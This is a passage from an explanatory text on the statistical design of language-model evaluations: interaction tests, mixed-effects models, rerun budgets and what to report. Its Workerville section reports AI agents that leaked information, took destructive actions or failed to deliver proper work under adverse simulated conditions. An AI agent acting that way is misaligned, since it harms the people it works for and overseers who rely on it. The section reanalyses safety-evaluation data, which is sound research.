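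If λ is negative, a helpful method improves strong models less than weak ones, as happens when strong models are close to 100%. The test compares the part of the remainder that fits this pattern with the rest. In the three-by-three table above, the squared remainders add up to 6, and the pattern accounts for 0.75 of that. Noise alone would account for 1.5 on average, so there is no sign of such an interaction.

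Simecek and Simeckova (2012), in *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test*, showed by simulation that Tukey's test has very low power against interactions more general than a product of row and column effects. For example, if a method helps half the models and harms the other half equally, its column effect is zero, and so is that product. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that a method works equally well for all models.

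Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. Suppose a method raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%. The gains are 10 points and 3 points, but the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 1.5 in both cases, so an analysis of log-odds would find almost no interaction.

Two other tools are meant for experiments in which every factor has two settings, such as worked examples on or off and step-by-step reasoning on or off. Cuthbert Daniel's *half-normal plot*, from 1959, sorts all the estimated effects by size and plots them against the sizes expected from noise alone. Small effects fall roughly on a straight line, and real ones stand out above it. Russell Lenth turned this idea into a test in 1989. It estimates the noise from the smaller effects in two steps:

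$$s_0 = 1.5 \times \text{median}\,|\text{effect}|, \qquad \text{PSE} = 1.5 \times \text{median of those}\ |\text{effects}| < 2.5\,s_0$$

The course notes *Chapter 4 Factorial experiments* apply the pseudo standard error (PSE) to a drug-manufacturing experiment at GlaxoSmithKline that ran each of the 16 combinations of four factors once. The experiment estimates 15 effects on the yield, counting interactions. Their median size is 0.645 percentage points, and multiplying this by 1.5 gives an s₀ of 0.97. Dropping the four effects above 2.42, which is 2.5 times s₀, leaves 11 with a median of 0.44, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives a PSE of 0.66. The effect of temperature, 8.12 points, is 12 times the PSE and clearly real. After a correction for 15 tests, the effect of the reagent is also significant, and its interaction with temperature is just significant.

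Lenth's method assumes *effect sparsity*, meaning that most effects are close to zero. If most were real, the method would treat them as noise. According to *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014), an astronomy paper, the method is unreliable when nearly all the effects, or none, come out significant.

*A Comparison of Methods for Identifying Location Effects in Unreplicated Fractional Factorials* (2019) investigates whether unequal noise causes such methods to give wrong results. Language-model grids probably have unequal noise, since the standard deviation between runs of the coding agents described earlier ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A team with item-level results can estimate the noise directly, so these methods are more useful to a reader who has only the published scores.

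### Models as a sample of models

*Mixed-effects models* analyze items, models and methods together. They include *fixed effects*, which concern the particular items, models or methods in the study, and *random effects*, which treat them as a sample from a larger population.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats questions as random and models as fixed. With two models, the analysis gives the same result as a paired test, and it extends to any number of models. On six small open models and 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. The standard error depends on which random effects are included. A first attempt, with a random effect only for each question's subject, gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference, about the same as if the models had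 answered separate questions. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30.

Because the models are fixed, these results are about those six models. To say something about a method's effect on other models, a team must treat the models as random too. The gain from a method on model m and item i can be written as

$$\text{gain}_{mi} = \gamma + a_m + b_i + e_{mi},$$

where γ is the average gain, $a_m$ is how much more than average the method helps this model, $b_i$ is how much more it helps on this item, and $e_{mi}$ is everything else, including run-to-run noise. With M models and n items, the average gain has a variance of

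$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{M} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{Mn}.$$

When the same items suit the method in all models, the standard error for eight models is 0.98 points. It rises to 1.21 if the true gain varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ten times as many items would reduce it to 0.77, but with only eight models, no number of items could bring it below 0.71.

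Many analyses leave out $a_m$ and use a *random intercept*, which lets some models score higher than others but assumes the method helps them all equally. Barr et al. (2013) found that such analyses generalize poorly when people or test materials differ in how they respond to a treatment. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a similar problem in studies of how well AI grades short answers, where simpler analyses led to overly optimistic conclusions.

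The argument for treating materials as random goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who in 1973 criticised language researchers for testing people on a short list of words and then drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words, so a result could depend on the words they happened to choose. Later software made it possible to treat people and words as random at the same time (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008). Someone who tests prompts on eight models and concludes that a prompt helps "language models" is making the mistake Clark described.

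There are exceptions. As R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out, a single case can disprove a claim that something always happens, so one model that a prompt clearly harms refutes the claim that the prompt helps every model. A fixed set is also acceptable if its members hardly differ from the rest of the population. A company that uses only the eight models it tested doesn't need to generalize to others.

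Treating models as random in the analysis doesn't make them a random sample. Researchers usually pick models that are well known, affordable or easy to access, and they can't pick from next year's models. Yates thought a representative selection of crop varieties could support a conclusion about the others if all of them responded similarly to fertilizer. The same reasoning works for models if the selection covers different developers, sizes and training methods. Even then, eight models give only a rough idea of how much a gain varies across models, since the 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about two-thirds to twice the estimate. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence models' judgments, found a consistent pattern in 12 models from five providers but limits its conclusions to the model families it tested.

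### Workerville

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent's working conditions affect its safety. It gave agents 210 tasks under 16 conditions, which varied the attitude of a simulated supervisor, the behaviour of other agents, and the agent's memory of past events. Each of these factors could be positive, neutral or negative. Each of six models ran the whole grid once at temperature 0, and a judge model decided whether the agent had leaked information, done something destructive or failed to deliver proper work.

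The main effects were very large. Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one increased information leaks by 46.8 percentage points, and all six models leaked more. In the group of conditions with two or three negative influences, leaks were 42.8 points higher than in the neutral baseline, and destructive actions were 37.7 points higher.

Luo and colleagues report sign tests with p-values below 0.001 for these group effects. They don't explicitly state the unit of analysis, but it must be the task, because a sign test on six models can't give a p-value below 0.031. The tests therefore show that the effects hold across many tasks for these six models. To compare two conditions, they use McNemar tests that pool about 1,000 pairs of results, one for each model and task, and treat the pairs as independent. The paper accurately describes the outcome as "within-sample reliability", but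 these tests provide little evidence about how another model would perform.

For example, the published 95% interval for the supervisor's effect on leaks runs from 43.5 to 50.0 points, but the increases for the six models ranged from about 10 points for Tencent's HY-3 to 67 for GPT-5.2. An interval based on the variation between models would run from about 22 to 71 points. That interval still excludes zero, so an adverse supervisor would probably increase leaks in similar models too, but the size of the increase is hard to predict.

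Another result depends much more on the choice of unit. When the supervisor was adverse, adding protective colleagues reduced leaks by 6.3 points in the pooled analysis, with a corrected p-value of 0.002. The changes for the individual models were as follows:

| Model | Change in leaks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −21 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −19 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −12 points |
| HY-3 | −2 points |
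| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | +14 points |

When each model counts as one observation, the average change is less than one standard error from zero. The differences between models are too large to be mostly noise, since each change has a standard error of about 4 points by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Protective colleagues helped three models considerably and probably made Qwen worse, which is a more informative description than "partial buffering", the term Luo et al. use for the effect.

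The conditions in the grid also interacted. Agents leaked information in 16.5% of cases with no negative influence, 60.1% with two negative influences and 50.3% with all three. The drop from two to three was significant in every pooled comparison, but it occurred in only five of the six models, and a sign test across models gives p = 0.22.

### Related models

Eight models from eight developers are better evidence than eight versions of the same model. The six models that Mandujano Reyes compared, for example, come from only three families, and half are versions of Mistral 7B. If eight models came from four families whose members always responded alike, a method that won on all eight would have only four independent wins, and the p-value would be 0.125 instead of 0.0078.

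If the gains of any two models have correlation ρ, averaging over M models reduces the variance only as much as averaging over M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent models. Eight models with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Models from different companies may also respond alike if they learned from similar data, so even the number of developers can overstate the amount of independent evidence. A team can at least report the gains by model family and check whether its conclusion still holds after leaving out each family in turn.

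### What the average means for one model

A developer who uses only one model needs to know how a method affects that model, and the average over eight models can be misleading. But the gain measured on that model alone is very noisy, so the best estimate usually lies between the two. Suppose a method gains 3 points on average but loses 1 point on the developer's model. If true gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a single measured gain has a standard error of 1.65 points, shrinkage keeps about 60% of the model's 4-point deviation from the average. The estimated gain is then about 0.6 points, so the method probably does little for this model, but the observed loss is not good evidence of harm.

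## How many runs, how many items, and which configurations to repeat

A team with money left after a single-run grid can rerun configurations on the same items, add new items, or test a few configurations more thoroughly. If a configuration runs R times on n items, and nothing shifts a whole run at once, the variance of its average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{across}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{R}\right).$$

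More items shrink both parts, while reruns shrink only the second.

### What reruns do for one score

Dividing the variance for one run by the variance for unlimited runs gives the most that repetition can achieve, which is a factor of

$$1 + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{across}}}.$$

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call this the *variance ceiling*. In the running example it is 1 + 0.05/0.18, or 1.28. Even unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the confidence interval of a single score by only about 12%.

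Zhou's team measured the ceiling on 99 recent LeetCode problems. They gave each problem to 16 models with two different prompts and five runs per prompt, and LeetCode's own judge checked the resulting 15,840 programs. They left two models out of the summary because the settings for those models had not been consistent. For the other 14, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Repetition could narrow the interval by at most 23% for the most variable model and 14% for the median one. The gain is limited because on about 80% of problems, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed, which left nothing to average out.

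These ceilings apply to one benchmark at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, collected 50 answers to every item from four open models at a temperature of 0.7. Their *hierarchical model* gives each item its own probability of success and treats each answer as a coin flip with that probability, as in the running example. Their published standard errors imply that 50 runs cut the variance of a score by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, but about 4 for Ministral 8B on MuSR, a reasoning test. A team can't rely on a ceiling measured on someone else's benchmark, but it can estimate its own from a few reruns.

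### Why reruns do more for a comparison

Zhou's result seems to contradict the finding in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging over runs greatly sharpens paired comparisons. Both are correct, because one is about a single score and the other is about a difference, in which most of the variation across items cancels. The ceiling for a difference is

$$1 + \frac{V_{\text{within},A} + V_{\text{within},B}}{\operatorname{Var}(p_A - p_B)} = 1 + \frac{0.10}{0.036} \approx 3.8,$$

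where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two configurations' probabilities of success on an item. Reruns can therefore reduce the variance of a difference by a factor of 3.8 in the running example, compared with 1.28 for one score. The table shows the standard errors on 500 items, in points, for performance on new items.

| Runs per configuration | One score | Difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.65 |
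| 2 | 2.02 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 1.90 | 0.85 |

The ceiling can be much higher for the difference between two models' scores. For two models that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, both trained from the same starting point, item-sampling error was about a sixth of the error between reruns, which implies a ceiling of about 37. A team that averaged 36 answers per task could detect a gap about a quarter the size of the smallest it could detect with one answer per task.

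Zhou's own leaderboard shows the opposite situation, because it had too few problems. Even with five runs per model and a paired analysis, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7%, but it came first in only 57% of resamples. The three distinguishable pairs were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart. The published results for those pairs imply ceilings of roughly 1.5 to 2.4 for the difference, so more reruns would have helped less than in the running example. The models came from different companies and had different strengths, and the low temperature kept run-to-run noise small.

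The mathematics test by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also fits this explanation. Going from one run to three lowered the standard error of a score by only about 5%, but two runs removed most of the changes in rank. They recommend two runs as the default for small teams.

### The mistake of pooling reruns

Suppose a team runs a configuration from the running example four times and gets 2,000 graded answers. Four answers to the same item are not four independent items, because an item that is too hard for the configuration will usually produce four wrong answers. The formula for a proportion would give a standard error of 1.07 points for 2,000 items, but it assumes the items are independent.

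| Question | Correct standard error | Pooled standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Score on new items | 1.96 points | 1.07 points |
| Score on these 500 items | 0.50 points | 1.07 points |

The pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.8 for new items and too wide by a factor of 2.1 for the fixed benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found similar errors in their data, where the typical pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the true score for new problems in only 60% to 72% of cases.

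The error for new items follows a simple formula. If ρ is the share of the total variance that lies across items (0.78 in the running example), pooling R runs makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (R-1)\rho}.$$

The mistake therefore grows with the number of runs. A team that pools 100 reruns would report an extremely precise score, even though it still has only 500 items.

Pooling also produces false differences. If a team runs two equally good configurations four times each and applies McNemar's test to all 2,000 pairs of answers, it will find a significant difference on new items in about 14% of studies instead of 5%.

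The team should instead average the runs for each item first. This gives 500 averages per configuration, or 500 average differences for a pair, and their spread gives the right standard error for conclusions about new items. For conclusions about the fixed benchmark alone, the team should use the variation between repeated answers to the same item.

### Runs and items for a 2-point gap

A power calculation shows how small the standard error must be to detect a given gap. For a 5% test to detect a true gap in 80% of studies, the gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. A gap of 1.96 standard errors puts the average result at the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 puts 80% of results above it. Detecting a gap of 2 points therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.71 points.

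On the fixed benchmark, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.41 points. Running each configuration four times halves this to 0.71, which is just enough.

For new items, no number of runs is enough. With 500 items, the standard error can't fall below 0.85 points, so even unlimited reruns would detect the gap in only about 65% of studies. The team needs more items, and the number depends on how often it runs each configuration:

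| Runs per configuration | Items needed | Answers per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Unlimited | 700 | unlimited |

A single run on 2,700 items is the cheapest option if new items are free. Four runs on 1,200 items need almost twice as many answers but fewer than half as many items, so they are a good choice when experts have to write and check every item.

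These numbers are for one comparison that the team chose in advance. If the team compares all 47 other configurations with a baseline and uses a Bonferroni correction, it needs about nine runs instead of four to draw conclusions about the fixed benchmark, or about 2,600 items instead of 1,200 to draw conclusions about new items.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that coding agents need about 9 runs each to detect a 2-point gap and 36 to detect a 1-point gap. Their formula is

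$$R \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\text{gap}}\right)^2,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. They used the median value in their experiments, 1.5 points. With the running example's 1.0 point, the same formula gives four runs for a 2-point gap, so the two results agree. Halving the gap always quadruples the number of runs.

The formula includes only run-to-run noise, so it applies to comparisons on a fixed benchmark. Suppose two such agents vary across tasks as much as two configurations in the running example. A team that ran each agent 36 times would detect a 1-point gap on those 500 tasks in 80% of studies, but would detect the same gap for new tasks in only about 19%.

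The formula also assumes that the team knows σ. If the team has only four scores per configuration and estimates σ from them, an ordinary t-test would detect the 2-point gap about two-thirds of the time instead of 80%. Estimating the noise from the answers to each item avoids most of this loss of power, as long as no random effect shifts all of a run's answers together.

### When an item costs more than a rerun

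The best number of runs depends on what an item costs. Let $c_{\text{item}}$ be the cost of a new item and $c_{\text{answer}}$ the cost of one graded answer. Then n items with R runs cost $n(c_{\text{item}} + R\,c_{\text{answer}})$. With a fixed budget, the variance of a score is proportional to

$$\left(V_{\text{across}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{R}\right)\left(c_{\text{item}} + R\,c_{\text{answer}}\right).$$

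Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on R. One, $V_{\text{across}}\,c_{\text{answer}}\,R$, grows with the number of runs, and the other, $V_{\text{within}}\,c_{\text{item}}/R$, shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the optimum that Zhou's team derived:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{across}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{answer}}}}.$$

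If items are free, R\* is zero and a single run is best. On the LeetCode problems, repeating runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs would have been optimal at about 88 times as much.

Comparisons in a grid change the calculation in two ways. Run-to-run noise matters more for a difference, which favours reruns. But 48 configurations share the cost of each new item, which favours new items. For the difference between two configurations in a grid of M, the formula becomes

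$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{0.036} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{item}}}{M\,c_{\text{answer}}}}.$$

| Cost of a new item | Best number of runs: one score | Two configurations | Grid of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 answers | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 1,000 answers | 17 | 37 | 8 |

Agent attempts are expensive. Kapoor's team paid just under $2 for each one, so a task that took $200 of an expert's time to write would cost as much as about 100 attempts. At that ratio, someone comparing two agents should run each about 12 times per task before paying for more tasks, but someone comparing 48 configurations should stop at two runs of each per task.

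The exact number of runs matters little. Five runs are optimal at a particular price per problem. Zhou's team calculated that if problems were ten times cheaper than that, five runs would be too many, and the interval would be 9% wider than with the best number. If problems were ten times more expensive, five runs would be too few, but the interval would be only 1.3% wider.

### Spending the budget across the grid

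Repeating every cell of a single-run grid reduces the winner's inflation but can't eliminate it. In the running example, if all 48 configurations are equally good, running each one three times would reduce the inflation from 2.6 to 1.9 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 1.3. The remaining 1.3 points come from items that happen to suit the winner, so only new items can remove them.

A *two-stage design* saves the repeat runs for the leading configurations, where the decision is close. The team first runs all 48 configurations once on the 500 items, for 24,000 answers. It then runs the top eight four times each on 1,200 new items, for another 38,400. The table compares this design with others, and its last column shows regret if the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

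| Design | Answers | Standard error of a difference | Inflation if all are equal | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of all 48 on 500 items | 24,000 | 1.65 points | 2.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Three runs of all 48 on 500 items | 72,000 | 1.18 points | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| One run of all 48 on 1,500 items | 72,000 | 0.95 points | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Two stages | 62,400 | 0.71 points (top eight) | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

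The two-stage design uses fewer answers than repeating every cell three times and compares the leaders much more precisely. The second stage has only 28 pairs, so a gap of 2.2 points is significant after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 6.7 points for all pairs in the original grid. This works only if the team uses the second-stage scores alone, because averaging them with the first-stage scores would bring back some of the luck that got the eight configurations selected.

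Some inflation remains because the team again picks the highest of eight scores. A team that can't accept 0.7 points of inflation can choose its winner after the first stage and use the second stage only to measure that winner's score, but the choice will be slightly worse.

The design's disadvantages are that it needs 1,200 new items and that its first stage may eliminate the best configuration. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best configuration is eliminated in about 6% of studies with eight survivors, and would be in nearly 20% with four. The loss is usually small, because when a good configuration misses the top eight, others about as good tend to make it.

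The design also works poorly for questions about methods. If the top eight configurations all use the same two methods, the second stage adds no data on the other four methods. A team that wants to know whether a method helps models in general should keep testing every method on every model, and add items or models.

### Dropping weak configurations early

A team can also save money during the first stage. In the running example, it could pause after 100 of the 500 items, drop every configuration more than about 10.5 points behind the leader, and still have at least a 95% chance of keeping the best one.

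How much this saves depends on how widely the configurations' true scores vary. If their standard deviation is 5 points, about 31 of the 48 would drop out, saving about half of the 24,000 answers. If it is 2 points, only about eight would drop out, saving 13%. Pausing more often would save more, but each extra pause could also drop the best configuration by chance, so the margin would have to be wider.

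The ophthalmology study's screen had only 26 questions, so one answer changed a score by 3.8 percentage points. A team using a screen that small can safely drop only configurations that are very far behind.

Another way to reduce compute is to drop items. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the test, but the remaining questions still contained 86% of the disagreements between the original model and one compressed version, and 89% for another. The ten initial runs take a lot of compute, so the method suits a team that will test many variants of one model. It is riskier in a grid of different models, because one model may fail questions that another always gets right. The shortened test also gives only a comparison, not a meaningful accuracy.

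When configurations have different numbers of runs, picking the one with the highest average is a poor way to choose, because an average over few runs is more likely to be high by luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing by a *lower confidence bound*, which is the average minus a margin for its uncertainty. In its experiments, the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation budget was small, and this rule made the choice more stable where results were noisy. In a grid where every cell has equally many runs and similar noise, the margin is about the same for every configuration, so the rule usually picks the one with the highest average anyway.

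### Randomising the settings that don't matter

Rerunning an identical prompt can't measure how much the score depends on that prompt. Suppose that harmless changes, such as the order of the answer options or the choice of worked examples, shift each model's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that different models do best with different versions. If a team uses one version throughout, the standard error of the difference between two models is then about 2.7 points instead of 1.65. Adding items doesn't reduce the extra error, because every item uses the same version.

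In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose drawing these settings at random for each item, running the evaluation several times and averaging the results. Each version then affects only a few items, so its effects mostly cancel within a single run. In the example, the extra error would fall from 1.5 points per model to less than 0.1. They report that the method matches the stability of earlier approaches with less than half the computation. All configurations should get the same random settings on each item, so that the comparison stays paired.

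The alternative is to run the whole dataset with several complete prompts. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a recipe for deciding how many:

1. Choose how close the estimate must be. They suggest that it should be within 0.01 of the true value with a probability of at least 90%, for both the average score and its variance across prompts.
2. Define the set of prompts that mean the same thing, for example by varying the wording and the format.
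3. Run one reference model with many of these prompts (they used 100) and find the smallest number that would have been close enough.
4. Evaluate every model with that many randomly chosen prompts and report the whole distribution.

If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging over seven prompts is enough to get within 1 point of the true average 90% of the time. In tests of five leading models on three benchmarks, the number of prompts needed depended on both the model and the dataset. The reference runs are expensive, but a cheaper model can sometimes be used for them. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

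Randomising prompt details makes the score an estimate of performance with a typical prompt, which is useful for comparing models but less useful to a developer who will use one fixed prompt. When a grid compares prompting methods, researchers should randomise only the details that aren't part of the method.

### Repeating scaffolds, benchmarks and training

The same reasoning applies to anything that a study holds fixed but wants to generalise over. Hardy and colleagues express the reliability of a ranking of models as

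$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×task}}}{n_{\text{tasks}}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{n_{\text{scaffolds}}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{n_{\text{tasks}}\,n_{\text{scaffolds}}}}.$$

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by the number of tasks. If the variance in which scaffold suits each model is half as large as the variance between models, testing with only two scaffolds limits reliability to 0.8, even with infinitely many tasks.

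In the leaderboard data that Hardy's team analysed, adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75, and a better allocation of the budget could cut the cost by up to 83%. The exact numbers are uncertain because they are projections from a statistical model and each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Still, for ranking models regardless of scaffold, a third scaffold may be a better use of the budget than another thousand tasks.

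For methods that involve training, each repeat should include the training. Suppose again that a configuration's true score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the standard error of the difference in score between two training methods on 500 items.

| Design for each method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One trained model, one run | 2.2 points |
| One trained model, five runs | 1.8 points |
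| One trained model, unlimited runs | 1.6 points |
| Two trained models, one run each | 1.6 points |
| Five trained models, one run each | 1.2 points |

Training a second model is as useful as rerunning the first an unlimited number of times, because each new model samples the randomness in training as well as in decoding. Training usually takes far more compute than a test run, so a team may be unable to retrain all eight models. It could retrain only the few configurations that reach the second stage, or limit its claims to the models it trained.

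### A pilot before the full budget

Nearly all of these calculations depend on the average within-item variance, which you can't estimate from a single run. Zhou and colleagues argue that on a benchmark like theirs, measuring this variance is the main reason to repeat runs, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

A pilot can be small. In the running example, a team could rerun eight of the 48 configurations on 100 items each, which takes 800 answers, or about 3% as many as the full grid. The two runs would disagree on about 80 of these, enough to estimate the average within-item variance to within about 11%. The estimate for any one configuration would be much rougher. On Zhou's 99 problems, the 95% interval for one model's variance ceiling was typically 0.54 wide after two runs and 0.39 after three, while the median ceiling was only 1.34.

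The reruns must also be independent. If a provider saves an answer and returns it again, the configuration will look perfectly repeatable. Zhou's team sent all five requests for a problem in one batch job, so they couldn't detect slow changes at the provider. They suggest recording the time of each request or mixing the order. In a grid, mixing requests from all the configurations also spreads the effect of any server problem across the whole table instead of concentrating it in one column.

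Complete reruns can expose problems that a formula would miss. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the best and worst of Zhang's 50 runs of Llama 3.1 8B were 18.6 points apart. If every answer had varied independently, the range would have been about 3 points, based on the published standard errors. Two of the other models had roughly that range. Something must have shifted whole runs of Llama, such as a failure to read its answers correctly. The paper attributes the variation to ordinary sampling, but averaging over runs is the wrong remedy for such a fault.

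Having a model answer each item several times can also reveal faulty items. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong but kept giving the same answer to. They found 18, of which 8 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

Evaluators who regularly publish rankings tend to use more runs than a pilot needs. Epoch AI, for example, often runs each model 8 to 16 times. With the noise of the running example, 8 runs would detect a 1.4-point gap on the fixed benchmark in 80% of studies, and 16 runs would detect a 1-point gap. If the comparison is meant to generalize to new items, the detectable gap would fall only from 2.8 to 2.6 points. Many runs therefore make the most sense for small benchmarks that can't easily grow, or for tracking changes on the same items over time.

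### What to report

A reader can judge a grid, and often correct it, if the researchers publish the following:

- The number of configurations they tried, including those they dropped after a pilot or never put in the table. The winner's inflation depends on the whole search.
- How they chose the winner, which comparisons they planned before seeing the scores, and how they corrected for the number of tests.
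- The number of items, runs, prompts and trained models behind each score. "Five runs" could mean five answers from one trained model or one answer from each of five.
- Which question each error bar answers. An interval for these items can be several times narrower than one for new items.
- The variance across items and the variance within items, if there were repeated runs. Other teams can use these to plan their own studies.
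- The settings that the software really sent. The logs in Zhou's study listed a sampling setting for Claude that the requests never contained, and the researchers had to reconstruct the true settings from their code.
- Missing answers and what happened to them. When five requests to GPT-4.1 returned nothing, Zhou's team removed that problem for all 16 models, which kept the comparisons paired and changed no score by more than 0.72 points.
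- For agents, the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts and the share solved every time, as Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. Two agents with the same average can differ a lot in how dependable they are.

The most useful thing to publish is the result for every item in every run. In the running example, this is a table of 24,000 zeros and ones, which takes up less space than a small photo. With this table, a reader can run McNemar's test on any pair, estimate the winner's inflation, or compare a new configuration with the old ones item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* relied on such files from many benchmarks, and it asks leaderboard maintainers to release them, ideally with several answers per item. If the questions must stay secret, researchers can replace them with anonymous item numbers, and all these calculations still work.
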